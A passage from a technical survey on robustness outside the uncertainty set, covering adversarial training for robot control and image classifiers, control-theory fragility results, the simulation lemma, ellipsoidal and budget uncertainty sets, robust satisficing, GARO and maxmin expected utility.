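Their training method, GRAD, builds a growing population of agents and attackers, as PSRO does. They tested it on five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and trained a new attacker from scratch against each finished policy. Under time-correlated attacks on the sensors, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. When the attacker changed the humanoid's actions instead, GRAD's lead was 40% for correlated attacks and 17% for ordinary ones. Some of this lead may come from longer training, since GRAD trained for two to five times as many steps as the competing methods that used a learned attacker.

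The set here already includes correlated disturbances. The correlated attacker obeys both limits, so an attacker that obeys only the first could make all the same moves. A policy that withstands ordinary attackers but loses to a correlated one has therefore failed inside the set, as KataGo did.

One of Liang and colleagues' measurements supports this reading. Against WocaR, one of the older methods, the attack worked well with $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and did less damage as they loosened the limit. A looser limit permits everything a tighter one does, so the best attack cannot have become weaker, and the search for it must have become harder. Liang and colleagues likewise suggest that a smaller range of choices helps the attacker find an effective strategy.

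Training on random noise, by contrast, prepares an agent for one probability distribution of disturbances. If each push is equally likely to come from the left or the right, independently of the last, a hundred in a row from one side will practically never occur. A steady wind, which always pushes from the same side, therefore lies outside that distribution.

### More of the same, or something new

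Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the strength of a disturbance. They fine-tuned agents controlling a simulated cheetah against sensor errors of one fixed strength, then tested them at other strengths. The agents did well at the strength they had trained on, but this robustness carried over poorly to much stronger or much weaker attacks. A worst-case guarantee for all errors up to a given strength would cover the weaker attacks. But the attacker in training always used its full strength, so the agents never trained on weaker attacks.

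Drawing the attack strength at random during training gave robustness over a wider range, and an adaptive rule for choosing the strength did better still. At each moment, the rule estimates how much an attack of a given strength would reduce the agent's return. It aims for a strength at which the agent can still recover a chosen fraction of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed returns. A fraction of 0.6 worked best. These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting.

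*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* tests its agents on a kind of disturbance absent from their training. The agents train against an adversary that pushes them. The test removes the adversary and instead changes the robot's physical properties, such as mass, friction and joint damping. On a walking task, the best version of the new method averaged 264 across these changes, compared with 214 for the method it extends. On a hopping task, the averages were 132 and 93. The standard deviation across five training runs was about 47 for walking and above 130 for hopping, so the hopping result is weak evidence.

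The paper's claim of generalization to disturbances "beyond those encountered during training" is based on a different test, in which a new adversary trains against the finished policy. On the walking task, the new method scored 300 and its predecessor 254. But the new adversary disturbs the robot in the same way as the old one, so the result is not evidence about other kinds of disturbance. It suggests that the new method's original search was more thorough.

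Liang and colleagues trained an agent only against small hostile changes to its actions, then tested it by replacing its chosen action with a random one up to 20% of the time. Both disturbances affect the action, but a random replacement can fall outside the set because it can differ from the intended action by more than the training limit. Their training method, GRAD, did better across the range of replacement rates than methods designed for disturbed actions.

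The benchmark by Gu and colleagues covers more than sixty tasks and can disturb several channels at once, so it is suitable for testing whether robustness transfers to disturbances absent from training. Their comparison of robust methods does not test this, because the disturbances were also present during training. They also ran a standard algorithm, PPO, on the simulated cheetah with random noise in its readings or actions, and performance fell faster when the noise appeared only after training. In another test, a language model chose false readings for a four-legged robot. These did more damage than random noise from the same range, so a robot that copes with random errors in a channel may still be vulnerable to chosen ones.

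### Image classifiers from 2018 to 2022

Researchers have measured transfer most thoroughly in image classification, mostly several years ago on networks that are small by today's standards. An attacker alters a picture so that the network mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. The usual attacks limit either the change to each pixel ($L_\infty$) or the square root of the summed squared changes ($L_2$). *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) calls this setup a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security problems.

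Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks against eight attacks. Four of the attacks were new, including simulated fog and snow whose details the attacker optimizes. They averaged each network's accuracy under the six attacks other than $L_\infty$ and $L_2$, scaled so that a score of 100 matches the accuracy of the best networks trained against each attack.

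An undefended network scored 14.0. Training against small $L_\infty$ changes, of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, raised the score to 42.3. Training against changes of up to 32 levels raised it only to 31.8, even though the network resisted $L_\infty$ attacks better than it did after the 4-level training. Robustness to the training attack therefore carried over in part to other disturbances, but increasing it past a certain point made the network less robust to them. Tests with only $L_\infty$ attacks would have shown steady improvement over most of this range.

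Training against $L_2$ attacks did better, scoring up to 50.7, and helped substantially against every new attack except fog. Training against both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks took twice the computing power and reached 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image and uses no attacker, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images.

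Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to define a set broad enough to include most alterations that people would not notice. They pass both pictures through a neural network and measure the distance between the network's internal responses $\phi$:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

In a study with human volunteers, the average distance for each type of attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the alteration. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a classifier against attacks within a fixed distance. The table shows the percentage of images labeled correctly by networks trained in different ways. The last column counts an image only if the network labeled it correctly under all five attacks.

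| Trained against | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recoloring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| $L_2$ | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| Warping | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
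| Recoloring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Robustness often transferred in only one direction. Training against $L_2$ attacks gave 56.6% accuracy under JPEG attacks, which alter the compressed form of an image, but training against JPEG attacks gave only 1.8% accuracy under $L_2$ attacks. Training against recoloring helped against almost no other attacks.

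Perceptual training reached 32.5% without using any of the five attacks. But nearly all images vulnerable to $L_2$ or warping attacks were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so the set of disturbances used in training largely contained those two. Much of the gain therefore came from enlarging the set, and less from robustness outside it. Under the strongest perceptual attack, the same network labeled only 2.4% of images correctly, so training had not made it robust to the worst case inside the larger set either.

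Training a network against several attacks at once usually makes it somewhat less resistant to each than training against that attack alone. Using a set of small images, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one network against the most damaging of four attacks on each image. It resisted all four on 21.4% of images, compared with 1.0% for a network trained against $L_\infty$ alone. But its accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks was 25.7%, compared with 49.0% for the $L_\infty$-only network.

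Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. A simplified version of their example has two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature equals the class, and many weak, noisy features average $+\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other, where $\eta$ is small. If an attacker may shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, a classifier can defeat the attack by relying on the strong feature. If the attacker may instead make changes that add up to at most 2, a classifier can defeat the attack by relying on the weak features together.

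Suppose the first attacker takes an example of class $-1$ and raises all its weak features by $2\eta$, and the second takes an example of class $+1$ and changes its strong feature to $-1$. Both examples now have a strong feature of $-1$ and weak features that average $+\eta$. They follow the same distribution but belong to different classes, so no classifier can be right more than half the time when it faces both attackers.

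A classifier can also become too insensitive to changes in its input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits until people read a different digit, while staying within the distance that defenses treat as harmless. Networks that had learned to ignore changes of that size tended to keep the old, now incorrect label. The defenses rely on the correct label staying the same everywhere in the set, but for some images it changes.

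### Protection that creates exposure

Control engineers have an exact version of this trade-off. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ by some factor $|S(\omega)|$, and a factor below 1 means protection. Hendrik Bode proved in the 1940s that

$$\int_0^\infty \log|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0$$

for linear systems that are stable without feedback and respond weakly enough at high frequencies. Any protection in one range of frequencies therefore requires amplification in another. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies from 0 to 1. If it spreads the amplification evenly between 1 and 11, it makes disturbances there 26% larger. If the hardware can respond only up to a frequency of 3, it makes them more than three times as large between 1 and 3. An aircraft that holds steady in slow gusts may shake more when the disturbance is fast.

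Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) found a more damaging case in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. An adaptive controller adjusts its own strength, or gain, while it runs. Existing proofs guaranteed stability for systems of a known form whose constants could take almost any value. The nominal system in their best-known example is

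$$\dot y=-y+2u,$$

where $y$ is the output and $u$ the control. With feedback $u=-ky$, this becomes $\dot y=-(1+2k)y$, which returns to zero for every positive gain $k$. In the model, raising the gain can never cause instability.

The simulated system also had a lag of roughly an eighth of a second between the control and its effect, which the model omitted. With the lag, the system is stable only if the gain $k$ is below about 17. A small persistent disturbance in the output leaves an error that the controller cannot remove, so the adaptation rule keeps raising the gain until the system becomes unstable. With a fixed gain of 1, the system would have stayed stable despite the lag and the disturbance, so the failure was caused by the adaptation rule, which was meant to protect against unknown constants. Later adaptive controllers limit the drift in the gain, for example by steadily pulling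 it back towards a preset value.

In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), Keel and Bhattacharyya studied errors in the controller. Standard robust design allows for errors in the system under control but assumes that engineers build the controller exactly as calculated. Using published examples, they showed that tiny changes to the coefficients of such controllers can destabilize the loop.

In their first example, the designers wanted a controller that would still work if the system's gain rose to 3.5 times its nominal value. The resulting controller has 14 coefficients, ranging in size from 3 to about 380,000. Raising the smallest coefficient from 3 to 3.16, or by 5%, is enough to cause instability. Relative to the length of the vector of all 14 coefficients, this is a change of about two parts in ten million, which makes it sound smaller than it is.

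More seriously, the controller tolerates almost no decrease in the system's gain. With the published coefficients, the loop remains stable if the gain rises 3.5-fold but becomes unstable if it falls by 0.1%. The design required protection only against increases, and the nominal system was at the edge of the protected range.

Mäkilä replied in a published comment (1998) that fragility depends on how engineers represent the controller. For example, all ten roots of the polynomial $(s+1)^{10}$ are at $-1$, but subtracting one ten-billionth from its constant term moves each root by 0.1. If a computer stores the ten factors separately, the same error in one factor moves one root by only one ten-billionth. A better representation can reduce the effect of rounding errors, but it does not help when the system's gain falls by 0.1%.

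In *How to Escape from the Fragility Trap* (1998), Kaesbauer and Ackermann looked for designs that avoid this fragility. In this example, simply multiplying the controller's gain by 1.87 puts the nominal system in the middle of the protected range, and the loop then tolerates any system gain from 0.53 to 1.87 times nominal. Keel and Bhattacharyya had offered their examples as a caution, and the examples do not establish that every optimal controller is fragile.

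In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle studied model forests in which a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and a designer places firebreaks where sparks are most likely. The designed forests were dense and lost little to the expected fires, but were highly sensitive to unexpected sparks and design flaws. Carlson and Doyle later described such systems as "robust, yet fragile".

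A row of 100 plots, each holding one tree except for a single empty plot that serves as a firebreak, shows how this works. If sparks always land in the first 10 plots, the best place for the break is plot 11, where it limits each fire to 10 trees. With the break at plot 50, each fire would burn 49. If sparks turn out to be equally likely everywhere, the average loss is 80 trees with the break at plot 11 and 49 with the break at plot 50. If a tree grows in the break at plot 11, the loss is greater still, because every fire burns the whole row. This fragility to unplanned disturbances and flaws is a pattern found in models. Unlike Bode's integral, it is not a theorem that holds for every well-designed system.

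### When robustness carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give conditions under which training against one set $S$ of alterations helps against another set $T$. If $S$ contains $T$, a guarantee over $S$ already covers $T$. The hard case is a $T$ that contains $S$ and more. Suppose a network first computes features $h(x)$ from an image $x$ and then classifies the features. The *variation* of $h$ over $T$ is the average, over images, of the greatest distance that an attacker can create between the features of two permitted versions:

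$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

If a change in the features can alter the loss by at most $c$ times its size, then the expected worst-case losses $L_S$ and $L_T$ satisfy

$$L_T-L_S\ \le\ c\,V(h,T).$$

The designer does not know $T$ and can measure variation only over $S$. Low variation over $S$ is informative only if it also limits variation over $T$, which happens when the model cannot be much more sensitive to changes in new directions than to those it was trained on. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, with features $h(x)=(x_1,\,b\,x_2)$, and the training attacks change only $x_1$. The variation over $S$ is then the same for every $b$. An attack that changes $x_2$ by the same amount can have an arbitrarily large effect if $b$ is large enough, so training gives no protection against it. But if $b$ must lie between $-B$ and $B$, the variation over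 attacks on both numbers is at most $\sqrt{1+B^2}$ times the variation over $S$.

Dai and colleagues prove a result of this type for linear features and attacks with different norms. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that the result may not hold for neural networks. Still, adding a penalty on variation over $S$ during $L_\infty$ training raised one network's accuracy under a combination of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 73%.

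Robustness can also carry over from one channel to another if the first disturbance can imitate the second. Take a cart on a level track with nominal mass $m$ and motor force $F$. If its true mass is $m'$, it accelerates exactly as the nominal cart would under an extra force

$$d=F\left(\frac{m}{m'}-1\right).$$

For a 1-kilogram cart with a motor force of up to 10 newtons, an extra 0.25 kilograms has the same effect as an opposing force of at most 2 newtons. A policy guaranteed safe against all pushes of up to 2 newtons is therefore also safe with the heavier load, provided that the return depends only on how the cart moves. If the mass doubles, the equivalent force can reach 5 newtons and the guarantee no longer applies. This reasoning led Pinto and colleagues to expect that training with pushes would help their robots on rougher ground. Practice with different masses does not prepare a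 policy for wind, however, because wind can move a cart that is at rest with its motor off, and extra mass cannot.

For a fixed policy, a sensor error can also be treated as an action disturbance, because an error $\delta$ changes the action from $\pi(s)$ to $\pi(s+\delta)$. If the action never changes by more than $K$ times the error, protection against action disturbances of up to $K\epsilon$ also covers sensor errors of up to $\epsilon$. A policy that switches abruptly from full left to full right has no such $K$. Near the switching point, a tiny sensor error can reverse its action, and protection against small action disturbances does not cover a change that large.

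## Bounds on performance outside the set

Returns usually change gradually as the environment changes, so a cart that can withstand every push of up to 2 newtons will rarely crash at 2.01. A policy sometimes does well even far outside its uncertainty set. But the minimax theorem does not bound performance outside the set, and getting a bound requires a further assumption.

### How far the return can fall

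Suppose the true kernel $P$ is outside the set but close to some member $P'$. At every state and action, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most $d$. Suppose also that each reward lies between 0 and $R$ and depends only on the current state and action. Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be the minimax policy's expected returns from state $s$ under $P$ and $P'$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between them at any state. The immediate reward is the same under both kernels, so

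$$V'(s)-V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s')-P(s')\big]V'(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\big[V'(s')-V(s')\big],$$

where $P(s')$ and $P'(s')$ are the probabilities of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. The first sum moves at most $d$ of probability between states whose values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so it is at most $dR/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of differences no larger than $\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta\le\gamma dR/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, which rearranges to

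$$\Delta\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,d\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The policy earns at least its guaranteed value $v^*$ under $P'$, so it earns at least $v^*$ minus this amount under $P$. Researchers call this result the simulation lemma, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh.

If $d=0.01$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, any policy's return is at most 10 and the loss is at most 0.9. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.99, these limits become 100 and 99, so the bound on the loss is almost uninformative.

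Part of the problem is the proof. It counts another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after more than 100 steps it has counted more probability than exists. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability on which the two models still agree, which is at least $(1-d)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

$$\Delta\ \le\ \frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

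The loss is now at most 0.83 out of 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 50 out of 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. No proof can tighten these bounds without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches them. In the model, a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but in reality it has a 1% chance at each step of an accident, after which it earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$, this error of one percentage point roughly halves the return.

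The loss is much smaller when the system can recover. The courier who always services the van has a guaranteed value of 70, assuming a serviced van never breaks. If it breaks 1% of the time, the true kernel is outside the set and the return is 67.6, a loss of 2.4. The simulation lemma's bound on this loss is 27, because the courier's rewards range from −20 to 10. But a broken van is back at work a month later, so in the model a breakdown lowers the courier's value by only 27, from 70 to 43. Using this difference in place of $R/(1-\gamma)$ in the derivation gives a bound of $\gamma\times0.01\times27/(1-\gamma)=2.43$, which is almost exact.

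The courier can calculate the 27 from the model but must get $d$ from somewhere else. The derivation also assumes that the model lists every state, so it does not cover the theft of the van.

If the agent has to infer the state from sensor readings, errors in the sensor model matter too. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, bound the loss for a controller that uses a policy designed for the wrong model. They separately treat the more realistic case in which the controller also uses the wrong model to infer the state, which adds a second source of error. They show that a small Wasserstein distance between the assumed sensor and the real one is not enough for such bounds. For example, one sensor might always read 0, while another reads 0 in one state and 0.001 in the other. Their readings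 never differ by more than 0.001, but only the second sensor reveals the state.

### Errors that cancel out

A decision can also be safe outside its set because most errors don't harm it. Suppose a manager must set aside money for repairs to 100 vans. The repairs to each van $i$ will cost their forecast plus an error $z_i$ between −1 and 1, in hundreds of pounds. To be certain of having enough, the manager needs 100 (£10,000) more than the total forecast, in case every van's repairs cost the maximum.

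An *ellipsoidal* uncertainty set leaves out such extreme combinations. It contains only errors with $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}\le\Omega$, where the manager chooses $\Omega$. More generally, let $c_i$ be the most that item $i$ can add to the total cost. The largest overrun within the set is then $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}$. If the errors are independent and average zero, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

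$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i c_i z_i>\Omega\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i c_i^2}\Big]\ \le\ e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

An $\Omega$ of 3.03 keeps this probability below about 1%. Every $c_i$ is 1 for the vans, so the reserve is $3.03\times\sqrt{100}$, or about 30 instead of 100.

The reserve can be enough even if the errors are never in the set. Suppose each van costs exactly 1 more or 1 less than its forecast, with equal probability. Then $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$ is always 10, far above 3.03, yet the reserve is enough at least 99% of the time. It falls short only when the errors add up in one direction, which is rare because independent errors mostly cancel. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet note that bounds of this kind can be much tighter than the probability of leaving the set, and that this one does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities.

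Bertsimas and Sim proposed a set that is easier to explain to a manager in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Their *budget of uncertainty*, $\Gamma$, limits how many quantities can be at their worst together:

$$|z_i|\le1\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i|z_i|\le\Gamma.$$

If the $n$ errors are independent and symmetric, so that an overrun of any size is as likely as an equal saving, a reserve that plans for $\Gamma$ vans to cost the maximum falls short with probability at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. For 100 vans, planning for 31 to cost the maximum keeps the probability of a shortfall below 1%.

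Both bounds depend heavily on the errors being independent. If hard and mild winters are equally likely, and a hard winter raises every repair bill by 1 while a mild one lowers every bill by 1, the manager runs out of money half the time. The bounds also depend on symmetry, which makes the errors average zero. If the forecasts are too low by 0.4 per van on average, the expected overrun is 40, and a reserve of 30 will usually fall short even if the errors are independent. Finally, the bounds apply to one constraint at a time. A manager with twelve monthly reserves, each with a 1% risk of falling short, has up to a 12% chance of running short in at least one month.

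Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared several ways of dividing money among ten assets, based on 300 months of past returns. Portfolios based on a budget set were somewhat too cautious on the original data. But when the researchers altered every return by a random amount of up to 2%, these portfolios' trade-off between expected return and the chance of a loss hardly changed. Portfolios that were exactly optimal for the original data always did worse on the altered data than those from at least one robust method. This was a single random trial, although the survey describes its results as typical. The alterations were also independent, so the experiment does not test what happens when many returns fall together.

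### Setting a limit on the rate of decline

Some methods make performance outside the set part of the objective. Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023), trace *globalized robust optimization* to work by Ben-Tal and others in 2006. The method uses an inner set $U$ for the normal range of conditions and a larger set $Q$ for everything that could happen. It looks for the policy with the highest $v$ such that

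$$J(\pi,u)\ \ge\ v-\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(u,U)\qquad\text{for every } u\in Q.$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}(u,U)$ is the distance from $u$ to the nearest member of $U$, so it is zero when $u$ is in $U$. The modeler chooses $\alpha$, the loss allowed per unit of distance.

In the earlier two-action example, A always returns 0.6 and B returns $p$ on average. Choosing B with probability $q$ and A otherwise returns $0.6+q(p-0.6)$ on average. Let the inner set be $[0.7,0.9]$ and the outer set $[0,1]$. The policy returns $0.6+0.1q$ at the inner set's lower edge, and below that its return falls by $q$ per unit drop in $p$. If the modeler lets the return fall at a rate of at most $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy chooses B half the time. It guarantees 0.65 inside the inner set and returns $0.65-0.5\times0.3=0.5$ at $p=0.4$. The best policy would always choose A if $\alpha=0$ and always choose B if $\alpha=1$.

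Ghosh, Sharma and Shukla (2019), in *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games*, apply the idea to a game between an attacker and a system that guards a network of wireless sensors but has too little power to scan every channel all the time. The modeler knows an interval for each transition probability, and ordinary robust planning would ignore values just outside it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore let the outer set contain every possible transition kernel and limit how fast costs may rise with distance from the intervals. They prove that the game has an equilibrium if each player has finitely many actions. Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, take a similar approach when the uncertain object is a probability distribution.

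A modeler may find it easier to name an acceptable return than an inner set or a rate. *Robust satisficing*, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, starts from a target $\tau$ and a nominal model $\hat u$, and finds the policy whose return falls most slowly as the truth moves away from that model:

$$\min_{\pi,\,k\ge0}\ k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J(\pi,u)\ \ge\ \tau-k\,\mathrm{dist}(u,\hat u)\quad\text{for every } u\in Q.$$

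Take $p=0.8$ as the nominal model and 0.7 as the target. The solution is again to choose B half the time, with $k=0.5$. Always choosing B would return 0.8 under the nominal model, but its return would fall twice as fast if $p$ were lower.

The decline need not be linear. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the last term with $[k\,\mathrm{dist}(u,\hat u)]^m$. As the exponent $m$ increases, this term shrinks towards zero at distances below $1/k$ and grows without bound at distances above it. In the limit, the policy guarantees its target up to a fixed distance and guarantees nothing beyond it. An ordinary uncertainty set, whose guarantee stops at the boundary, is therefore the extreme case in a family of guarantees, most of which decline gradually.

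Two other papers connect satisficing to data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) shows that, with high probability, the true expected loss is at most $\tau+k\,r_N$, where $r_N$ shrinks as the number of observations $N$ grows. It also gives an upper limit on $k$ that depends on how sharply the loss responds to changes in the uncertain quantity. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) measures distance by a *conformal score*, which compares the actual outcome with the prediction. The resulting bound applies to the cost that actually occurs, not to an average.

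Two of the three objections Kurtz and van Parys raise to satisficing are that the target is arbitrary and that the problem may have no solution. In their delivery-hub example, an unbounded region makes the worst-case cost infinite at any distance above zero, so no finite $k$ is large enough. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) gives conditions under which a solution exists for every target less ambitious than the nominal optimum, but the hub example does not meet them.

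Their third objection is that satisficing solutions are often ordinary robust solutions "in disguise". Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under common convexity assumptions, some satisficing solution is also a minimax solution for a set of some radius. In the two-action example, A, B and every mixture of them have a worst return of 0.6 over the uncertainty set $[0.6,1]$, which has a radius of 0.2 around the nominal 0.8. Choosing B half the time is therefore also a minimax policy for that set. The satisficing guarantee for this policy is still more informative, because it also covers values of $p$ below 0.6.

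### One policy for every radius

A modeler who trusts a prediction but does not know how wrong it might be has no sound basis for choosing a radius. One old alternative is to minimize *regret*, the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy for the true model would earn. Kurtz and van Parys object that regret counts missed gains in favorable conditions as heavily as losses in bad ones. In their hub example, the location with the lowest worst-case regret had a higher worst-case cost than the nominal location for every size of the set.

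They propose *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, or GARO, which compares the policy with a different benchmark. Let $U_\rho$ contain all models within radius $\rho$ of the prediction. The *adversarial regret* of a policy at that radius is

$$A(\pi,\rho)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{u\in U_\rho}J(\pi',u)\ -\ \min_{u\in U_\rho}J(\pi,u).$$

This is the amount by which the policy's worst return falls short of the guaranteed value that a planner who knew $\rho$ could have achieved. GARO then solves

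$$\min_{\pi,\,\alpha\ge0}\ \alpha\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A(\pi,\rho)\le\alpha\,\phi(\rho)\quad\text{for every }\rho\text{ in a chosen range}.$$

The function $\phi$ determines how much more regret to allow at larger radii. Setting it to 1 limits the shortfall by the same amount everywhere. (Kurtz and van Parys use costs, for which the signs are reversed.)

In the two-action example, suppose the predicted $p$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ ranges from 0 to 0.8, so the true $p$ may be as low as 0. A planner who knew $\rho$ would choose B if $\rho$ is below 0.2 and A if it is above. The largest regret of a policy that chooses B with probability $q$ is either $0.2(1-q)$, when the prediction is exact, or $0.6q$, when $\rho$ is 0.8. These are equal at $q=0.25$. GARO therefore chooses B a quarter of the time, and its worst return is never more than 0.15 below that of the planner who knows $\rho$.

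Minimizing ordinary regret over all $p$ from 0 to 1 would mean choosing B 40% of the time, because that method also counts the gains A misses when $p$ is close to 1. At $p=0$, this policy returns 0.36, compared with 0.45 for GARO. But GARO's policy depends on the range of radii. If the modeler is sure the prediction is off by at most 0.4, GARO chooses B half the time and the largest regret falls to 0.1.

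Kurtz and van Parys tested the methods on a purchasing problem in which a buyer has to meet a requirement at the lowest cost, using 50 items with uncertain prices. They generated 5,000 price scenarios for each dataset and kept a fifth for testing. The ordinary robust method gave the best balance between average and worst cost when its ellipsoidal sets were very small. These sets contained none of the test scenarios and none of the scenarios used to build them, so the method's guarantees did not apply to any of the cases in which its decisions were tested.

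This is the best evidence for the objection that performance need not collapse at the edge of the set. Performance can hold up because of how the set affects the decision. Minimizing the worst-case cost over an ellipsoidal set is the same as minimizing the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Even a small multiple gives the buyer a reason to spread purchases instead of relying on a few items that look cheap, and spreading them helps whether or not the actual prices are in the set. With 50 prices varying at once, nearly every scenario is far from the average, just as the errors in the van example were always far from the forecast.

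With normally distributed prices, GARO's guarantees were tighter than those of the robust and satisficing methods in almost all test scenarios and settings. It also offered a good balance between average and worst cost. But when prices were occasionally extreme, some GARO settings led to higher worst-case costs than most of the other methods. GARO took about six seconds to run, while the others took around one.

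At any single radius, GARO's guarantee is no stronger than that of a robust policy designed for that radius. Kurtz and van Parys also do not promise that $\alpha$ will be small, and a large value means that no policy does well at every radius in the range. Their theory covers a single decision with uncertainty only in the objective, and they leave problems with several stages, such as the courier's, to future work.

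All of these methods still assume something about what the world can be like. The simulation lemma requires a limit $d$ on the distance between the true kernel and the set. The repair reserve allows errors outside its ellipsoid, but they must be bounded, independent and zero on average. Globalized robust optimization and robust satisficing require the truth to lie in the outer set $Q$, and GARO requires the prediction error to lie within its range of radii.

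Sometimes the weaker assumption is certain to hold. In the two-action example, the outer set contains every value from 0 to 1, so the probability $p$ cannot fall outside it. But the guarantees still depend on A's payoff being 0.6, as the ordinary minimax guarantee did.

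## Choosing when every model in the set may be wrong

Most of the bounds so far assume something about where the true model lies. Some decision theorists instead consider a person who has listed several models and suspects that none of them is right. They ask what rule a careful person should follow, and they judge a rule by the pattern of choices it produces. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, call such problems "D-open", meaning that the true model lies outside the decision maker's knowledge.

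### Unknown odds and maxmin expected utility

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Under *risk*, the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. Under *ambiguity*, a person has several probability models and does not know how much weight to give each. Under *misspecification*, the models' probabilities are wrong in ways the person does not know.

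Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that ambiguity affects choices. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or blue wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because red and blue would each need a chance below one half, and the two chances must add up to one.

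In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choices of this kind and derived a rule from them, *maxmin expected utility*. If $f$ is an option, $u(f)$ its payoff in units of utility, and $Q$ a set of probability models, the value of the option is

$$V(f)=\min_{q\in Q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[u(f)].$$

The person chooses the option with the highest value. This is the minimax objective again, now justified by axioms about choice. If $Q$ contains every possible mixture of balls, a bet on either color from the unknown urn is worth nothing, so the person prefers the known urn for both bets.

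### A price for departing from the models

Hansen and Sargent, two macroeconomists, took up the case of a person with one model $q$ who does not fully trust it. Their *multiplier rule* lets an adversary replace $q$ with any distribution $p$, but charges for the change:

$$V(f)=\min_{p}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\lambda\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of KL divergence. A small $\lambda$ penalizes large distortions only lightly, so it represents a decision maker's strong fear that the model is wrong. The penalty rises gradually with divergence, whereas a radius sets a sharp boundary.

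Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, extended the idea to a whole set of suspect models. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, then derived a general family of such criteria from axioms. The version with KL divergence is

$$V(f)=\min_{p}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\lambda\min_{q\in Q}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}
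=\min_{q\in Q}\ -\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big].$$

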